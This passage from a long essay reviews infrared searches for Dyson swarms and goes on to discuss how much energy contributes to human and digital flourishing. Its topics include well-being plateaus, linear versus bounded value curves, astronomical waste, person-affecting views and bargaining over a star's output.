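Most of these results come from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether the infrared light came from exactly where the star was. This method found no obvious problem with D or E, but *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope images from 2025 show a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. Candidates F and I could therefore also turn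 out to have galaxies close to them, and Zackrisson and colleagues think that faint galaxies of this kind may explain all seven original candidates.

They also explain why Suazo and colleagues underestimated the problem. Suazo's team calculated the chance of an overlap only for stars that WISE detected at long wavelengths, but some of those stars may have been detected only because a bright galaxy lay behind them. Applied to all five million stars, the same calculation gives about six overlaps within one arcsecond, though other checks would have removed some.

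Astronomers have also searched whole galaxies. Wright and colleagues report that a survey of about 100,000 galaxies could rule out only swarms that captured at least 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight, because dusty galaxies can look much like galaxies with swarms. Lacki found no sign of civilisations using the energy of a whole galaxy among some three million galaxies, and concluded that they effectively do not exist in the observable universe.

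### Why finding nothing proves little about what civilisations want

The searches put an upper limit on the share of stars with swarms, which is the share that have a capable civilisation multiplied by the share of those civilisations that build one. If one star in a million had a capable civilisation and all those civilisations built swarms, the 270,000 nearest stars would probably contain none. If one star in a thousand had a capable civilisation, fewer than 2 per cent of those civilisations could have built a nearly complete swarm at 300 K. Nobody knows how common capable civilisations are, so the result could mean that they are rare or that they don't want so much energy. The galaxy searches are more informative, because a single expanding civilisation among billions of stars might fill its galaxy, but they leave the same two explanations open.

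A civilisation could also use a great deal of energy and still escape notice. One that used a thousandth of its star's output would have 19 billion times as much power as humanity, but it would fall far below the one-tenth threshold of the 2024 search. Detection also depends on the temperature of the waste heat. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a civilisation short of building material would use fairly warm radiators, which suit infrared searches. One that wanted to get the most out of a limited stock of energy over cosmic time would use much colder radiators, which astronomers would have to look for at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis also consider civilisations that feed on a star's matter instead of its light, and these could look like ordinary pairs of stars.

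*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that human energy use has not been growing exponentially, and that at the observed pace a star would burn out before its civilisation could use all its light. But this assumes that every civilisation, including any that automated its industry, would follow the path of one species that relied on human workers. The paper also cites critics who say that the searches assume a "more-is-better" philosophy and that their failure may count against it. But the searches would also fail if the galaxy had no other civilisations to find.

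Telescopes can detect only civilisations that were active when the light left them, and collisions might soon destroy an abandoned swarm. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, propose searching the Moon for the dust instead. Tiny artificial grains could drift between the stars and settle there, and the lunar surface has collected material for about four billion years. They calculate that finding none in a cubic metre of lunar soil would mean Sun-like stars typically scatter no more than a tenth of an Earth mass of long-lived artificial debris.

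## How much energy bears on long-run flourishing

Wanting the whole output of a star doesn't mean that having it would make anyone better off. At today's levels of energy use, researchers can check whether more energy goes with longer and happier lives. Nobody has experience of far higher levels, and whether more energy would make lives better there depends on what makes a future good, which philosophers dispute.

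### Energy and well-being today

People in the poorest countries would gain from more energy. About 2.7 billion people cook on stoves whose smoke contributes to 3.5 million early deaths a year, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022). But the gains fade well below the level of energy use in rich countries. *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), by Rob Jackson of Stanford and colleagues, compares energy use with nine measures of well-being in up to 140 countries between 1971 and 2018. It finds that eight of the nine, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness, improve steeply and then level off between 10 and 75 gigajoules (GJ, a billion joules) per person a year. The exception is air quality, which keeps improving up to 125 GJ.

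The upper end of that range, 75 GJ a year, is a steady 2,400 watts per person. For 10 billion people, that is 24 terawatts, slightly more than humanity uses now. Jackson's team calculates that an equal share of world energy use in 2018, 79 GJ per person, could let everyone reach at least 95 per cent of the best performance on every measure, if energy were the only constraint.

Long-run flourishing usually depends on something other than energy. The researchers traced the best results countries achieved at each level of energy use, and typical countries did worse. National figures also leave out the energy used to make imported goods. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) cites other work that puts the point where gains fade at 100 to 150 GJ. *Energy-Sufficiency for a Just Transition*, a review of 18 studies, found estimates from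 60 to 221 GJ, with an average of 132 GJ.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues listed what a person needs and added up the energy required to provide it. They allow each person 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of water a day, and 4 kilograms of new clothes and at least 5,000 kilometres of travel a year, with one laptop for a household of four. With the best technology everywhere, this takes 15.3 GJ per person a year. Bigger homes, more meat and flying, and less advanced technology raise the figure to about 40 GJ.

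*The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) estimates much higher energy needs because it assumes Britain's present supply chains. With those supply chains, a similar bare standard of living takes 89 GJ. A more generous standard, based on what British focus groups considered the least anyone should have to live on, takes 165 GJ and includes universities, government and the occasional meal out. The more generous standard would also require a 53-hour working week, though robots could do that work.

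| Standard of living | GJ per person a year | Watts per person | Terawatts for 10 billion people | Multiple of present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living, best technology | 15.3 | 480 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Top of the range where most measures level off | 75 | 2,400 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Decent living, present supply chains | 89 | 2,800 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Average of 18 sufficiency studies | 132 | 4,200 | 42 | 2.1 |
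| British minimum for a good life | 165 | 5,200 | 52 | 2.6 |
| American average | 284 | 9,000 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Average of 20 billionaires | 121,000 | 3.8 million | 38,000 | 1,900 |

The first row counts only energy delivered to users, so it somewhat understates the need for primary energy. The last row comes from *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* (Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2026), which converted published estimates of the billionaires' carbon emissions into energy. Yachts accounted for nearly two-thirds of that energy.

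Estimates of the energy needed for a decent or good life differ by a factor of ten, but even the highest could be met with fewer than two doublings of present energy use. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take 44 doublings. If ten billion people lived like billionaires, they would release more heat than Earth could safely shed, but they would use only one ten-billionth of the Sun's output.

### Goods that nobody has invented

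Figures like these reflect what people can do with energy now. In 1850 the world used a little over 20 GJ per person, and burning twice as much wood would not have given anyone antibiotics. A study at the time might well have also found that well-being levelled off as energy use rose.

Some of the measures also have ceilings, so they would level off however good life became. Access to electricity cannot exceed 100 per cent of the population, and surveys of happiness usually ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10.

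New goods don't always take more energy, though. The 15.3 GJ that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow is less than average use in 1850, yet it is enough for hospitals, refrigerators and phones. So the plateau could move, but past inventions don't show whether it would rise or fall.

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) suggests that much greater mental powers and a much longer life might use vast resources. He notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but sees no clear reason why extra years of health or extra intelligence should soon lose their value.

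Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital mind could pay for more hardware to run faster, and that at first doubling the hardware would nearly double the speed. A mind that used a kilowatt at human speed would use about a megawatt at a thousand times that speed, and it would live through a thousand years of experience in each calendar year. If the last of those years were worth as much as the first, a thousand times the energy would give one individual a thousand times the benefit. The gains would shrink as the hardware approached its maximum speed, and perhaps sooner if the mind ran out of things worth doing.

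### How value might grow with energy

Let E be energy use, E₀ its present level, and V the value of the future compared with the present. The simplest possibilities are

Linear: V = a(E − E₀)

Logarithmic: V = a ln(E/E₀)

Bounded: V = M[E/(E + H) − E₀/(E₀ + H)]

where a and M are constants. On a linear view every extra watt adds the same value, while on a logarithmic view every doubling does. On a bounded view the total approaches a ceiling, and H is the energy use that gets halfway there from zero.

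The table shows what share of the gain from expanding present energy use to the Sun's whole output would be reached at each level of energy use. It assumes that people use energy equally well at every scale.

| Energy use | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded, H = present use | Bounded, H = 1,000 times present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times present use | 1 part in 190 billion | 15% | 98% | 9% |
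| 1,000 times | 1 part in 19 billion | 23% | 99.8% | 50% |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1 part in 2.2 billion | 30% | 99.98% | 89% |
| A million times | 1 part in 19 million | 45% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| A hundredth of the Sun | 1% | 85% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| The whole Sun | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the linear view, nearly everything that matters lies beyond Earth, and the last doubling of energy use brings half the gain. On the logarithmic view, the first thousandfold rise brings almost a quarter of the gain, and people get half of it by the time they use one part in 4.4 million of the Sun's output. On either bounded view, a full Dyson swarm is barely better than a tiny fraction of one.

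Evidence about how people value their own consumption favours the slower-growing curves, because most estimates of η in Ramsey's formula are 1 or more. A value of 1 gives the logarithmic curve, and any higher value gives a bounded one. At an η of 1.5, a hundredfold rise in consumption would bring 90 per cent of the maximum possible benefit. But these estimates come from people choosing among today's goods.

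*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of work on what makes a future close to the best possible, leaves out views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, as it does on a logarithmic curve. It argues that these views are less plausible than bounded ones, so the main choice is between linear and bounded views.

### Better lives and more lives

Extra energy can improve lives or support more of them. Even if each life benefits sharply less from each additional unit of energy, total value could still grow in proportion to energy, because a second happy person might count for as much as the first.

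Suppose that a life using w watts has a value of ln(w/s), where s is the power at which life is only just worth living. If energy use is E, then E/w people can live this way, and the total value is

V = (E/w) ln(w/s)

This is greatest when w is 2.72 times s, which gives V = E/(2.72s). The total is proportional to energy even though the value of each life is logarithmic.

With s set at 500 watts for illustration, going from present energy use to the Sun's whole output makes the total value about 23 times greater if the population stays at 10 billion. If the population can grow, the total becomes about 20 trillion times greater, and everyone lives on 1,360 watts, or 43 GJ a year. Someone who wanted the greatest total would therefore use the Sun's output to support an enormous number of fairly modest lives. This is a mild version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion,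 that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Someone who cared about average well-being would keep the population small and get the 23-fold gain.

Digital minds could make the gap wider. Shulman and Bostrom use the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need less energy than a human body, never fall ill, and feel pleasures that humans did not evolve to feel. It could also copy itself. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that copying is a different kind of advantage, since a large population can outweigh humanity even if none of its members is especially good at enjoying life. The objection seems right, and it matters to anyone who cares how well individuals live but not how many there are.

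It is also unclear how large the minds should be. Shulman and Bostrom explain that if well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the most total well-being. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best.

If minds could copy themselves freely, extra energy might not improve anybody's life. If the population doubled as often as the energy supply, the energy supply per mind would stay the same through all 44 doublings.

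### Astronomical waste

Bostrom calculates how much value would be lost by delaying the settlement of space if every worthwhile life counts equally, whenever and wherever it is lived. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to have 10¹³ stars. Using an estimate from Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains, he assumes each star could power a computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second. Running a human mind takes at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.

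If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses the potential for 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even if people had to remain biological, with only 10 billion around each star, the loss would exceed 10¹³ lives a second. The higher figure assumes that computers around each star perform 10⁴² operations a second. For a star like the Sun, that would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, a little over half the estimated limit for ordinary four-bit chips. The higher figure also assumes that such computers can have experiences that matter, which nobody has shown.

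Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should put almost all effort into reducing existential risk, even though these numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Existential risk is the risk of anything that would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause or prevent would probably last years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, 1 per cent of that time is 10 million years, so raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of about that length.

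The paper originally used the phrase for the loss caused by delay, but, as *Astronomical waste* explains, many writers now use it for the loss if humanity never expands at all.

Bostrom's argument also works for views on which friendship, character or beauty matter as well as happiness, provided that a significant part of what matters keeps adding up as the number of people grows. A bounded view doesn't meet that condition. Someone who holds one might still put safety first because extinction would destroy the good future within reach on Earth, but the size of the supercluster wouldn't be part of their reason.

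### Whose good counts

Many philosophers doubt that the absence of future people is a loss to anyone. On a person-affecting view, morality is about making people happy, and creating extra happy people is not a benefit in itself. Unused starlight would then be a loss only if people who exist anyway could have benefited from it.

Bostrom considers what somebody with this view should do. If nobody alive today will live to use the resources of space, the main harm of extinction is the loss of the 40 or so years the average person has left. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to others such as poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live to use those resources, perhaps because medicine stops ageing, the benefit to them could be enormous. They would have to stay alive until then, so speed would matter as well as safety.

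Around 60 million people die each year, which is a serious reason for speed, mainly in medical research. If AI could do that research, it would need far less energy than a hundredfold rise in supply would provide, and keeping people alive would not require a Dyson swarm.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version of the view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Different choices now will lead to different people being born, so the people who live through a hotter century would not have been born if we had kept it cooler. Few people accept this conclusion, and most who find the view attractive adopt a weaker form, such as giving extra weight to people who already exist.

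Another version holds that we have no duty to create happy lives, but that it is wrong to create miserable ones. On this view, energy is dangerous as well as useful. If even one mind in a billion suffered terribly, a swarm that ran 10²³ minds would contain 100 trillion suffering minds. Someone who thinks happiness elsewhere cannot make up for that suffering would prefer a small economy without such minds to a vast one that might include them.

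Environmental objections start with growth on Earth. Jackson told Stanford University that raising everyone to American levels of consumption could have "serious, possibly catastrophic consequences for the environment" even with renewable energy, because of the land and materials involved. Moving industry into space would address much of this concern. But it would not satisfy people who think Mercury or the night sky is worth preserving for its own sake, and a carelessly built Dyson swarm could make Earth uninhabitable.

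### Using energy well

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, asks how good the future would be if humanity survived. One of the essays, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, treats the future's value as a product of many factors, so one bad factor can ruin the whole. For example, a future that scored 80 per cent on each of ten factors would achieve only 11 per cent of the possible value.

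If the amount of energy is one factor and the value people get from each joule is another, then on a linear view

V = E × q

where q is the value per joule. A civilisation that used a millionth of the Sun's light as well as possible would do as much good as one that used all of it a millionth as well. Efficiency of this kind could easily vary that much. An owner who spent a star's output on weapons or on computing for its own sake might create almost nothing of value, however complete the swarm.

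Forethought argues that most plausible views, including most bounded ones, are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Bounded views look easier to satisfy because a modest amount of energy gets close to the ceiling. But a bounded view can be fussy if, for example, it caps the value of good things but not the badness of bad ones. A huge economy could then do worse than a small one because of harm that used only a tiny part of its energy.

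A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be very good. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a world worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible need not be barren or hollow. Even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that. On a linear view, this must be true if the Sun's output can be put to good use, because humanity's present energy use is only one part in 19 trillion of that output.

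### Sharing a star

People with different views of value could bargain over energy, because some of them need so little of it. Suppose two groups have an equal chance of winning all the Sun's output in a contest. If both value energy linearly, a guaranteed half is worth the same as an even chance of everything, so a deal only avoids the losses from fighting. If both value it logarithmically, half the output gives each group 98 per cent of the possible gain, compared with an expected 50 per cent from the contest. Tomasik argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

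The best bargains would be between groups whose views differ. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best one. They suggest that for humans it might be at least 90 per cent as good as having everything.

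A share of 0.01 per cent would be generous. If it came from the Sun alone, each of 10 billion people would have 3.8 terawatts, about a fifth of all the power humanity uses now. Whether that would be 90 per cent as good as having everything depends on how benefits grow with energy. On either bounded view in the table above, it would be over 99.99 per cent as good. On the logarithmic view, it would bring only 70 per cent of the gain, and humans would need nearly 5 per cent of the Sun's output to reach 90 per cent. If humans instead had 0.01 per cent of a whole supercluster's output, they would get 85 per cent of the gain from having all of it. The 90 per cent claim therefore holds for people whose wants have a ceiling, but anyone who expects to keep benefiting from every doubling has reason to bargain for a larger share.

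The later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that everybody should get at least a fantastically good life. Bostrom and Shulman propose with less confidence that each person should have at least a quadrillionth of all the resources within reach, and with even less that present-day humanity should control about 10 per cent of those resources. A quadrillionth of the Virgo Supercluster's output would be about 1 per cent of a star's, or 190 billion times what humanity uses today.

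The parties can also trade over location and timing. Bostrom and Shulman observe that people who want the greatest total of good things don't care where or when those things happen, so they could take distant galaxies in the far future. People with more ordinary wants could have what is nearby and available soon. Views based on duties and rights may not conflict with either group's wants, because according to *Super-beneficiaries* these views are usually insensitive to scale, and people who hold them might not care how anybody used another galaxy.

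Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers trade between people who partly agree about ethics the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential. But once a group has satisfied the wants that have a ceiling, its remaining wants may be linear, and two groups with opposed linear wants have little to offer each other. Some groups might also threaten to create things that others find terrible unless they get a larger share. And an agreement to protect a small human share would have to hold for a very long time against neighbours with ten thousand times the power.

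### Waiting, and leaving light unused

The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a century of delay in collecting its light wastes one part in 50 million of what remains. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that growth of about 10 per cent a year seems a good rate and that the world should slow the explosion in AI abilities. Energy use growing at 10 per cent a year would take about 300 years to reach the Sun's whole output, compared with 64 years at the slower of Binder's rates. The extra 240 years would waste about one part in 20 million of the Sun's remaining light. On a linear view, slower growth would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of permanent disaster by more than about one in 20 million.

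Discounting changes this. For someone who values each year 0.1 per cent less than the one before, simply because it comes later, a 240-year delay would remove 21 per cent of the total value. Philosophers who want to maximise total value usually reject this kind of discounting, though they may discount for the chance that civilisation will not last.

Slower growth is worse on views that focus on people alive today. A hundredfold rise in energy use takes 46 years at 10 per cent a year, and under ten years at Binder's rate. But the standards of living in the first table, apart from the billionaires', need less than a fivefold rise, which would take 16 years at 10 per cent growth. Most of the benefit to present people would come early at either rate, if they got a fair share.

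Waiting also keeps options open. Sunlight that nobody collects this century is lost, but later generations can still collect the rest. They could hardly put Mercury back together once it had been dismantled. This is a good reason to delay an irreversible project while people work out what they want from it, but a weaker reason to abandon it permanently, which on a linear view would give up nearly all the value the Sun could support.

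People who want the solar system left alone could perhaps make a deal even with those who hold a linear view. The linear side would lose almost nothing by sparing one star in a supercluster of 10 trillion, provided it could reach the others. Reaching them would take energy, but moving even a billion people would need only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.
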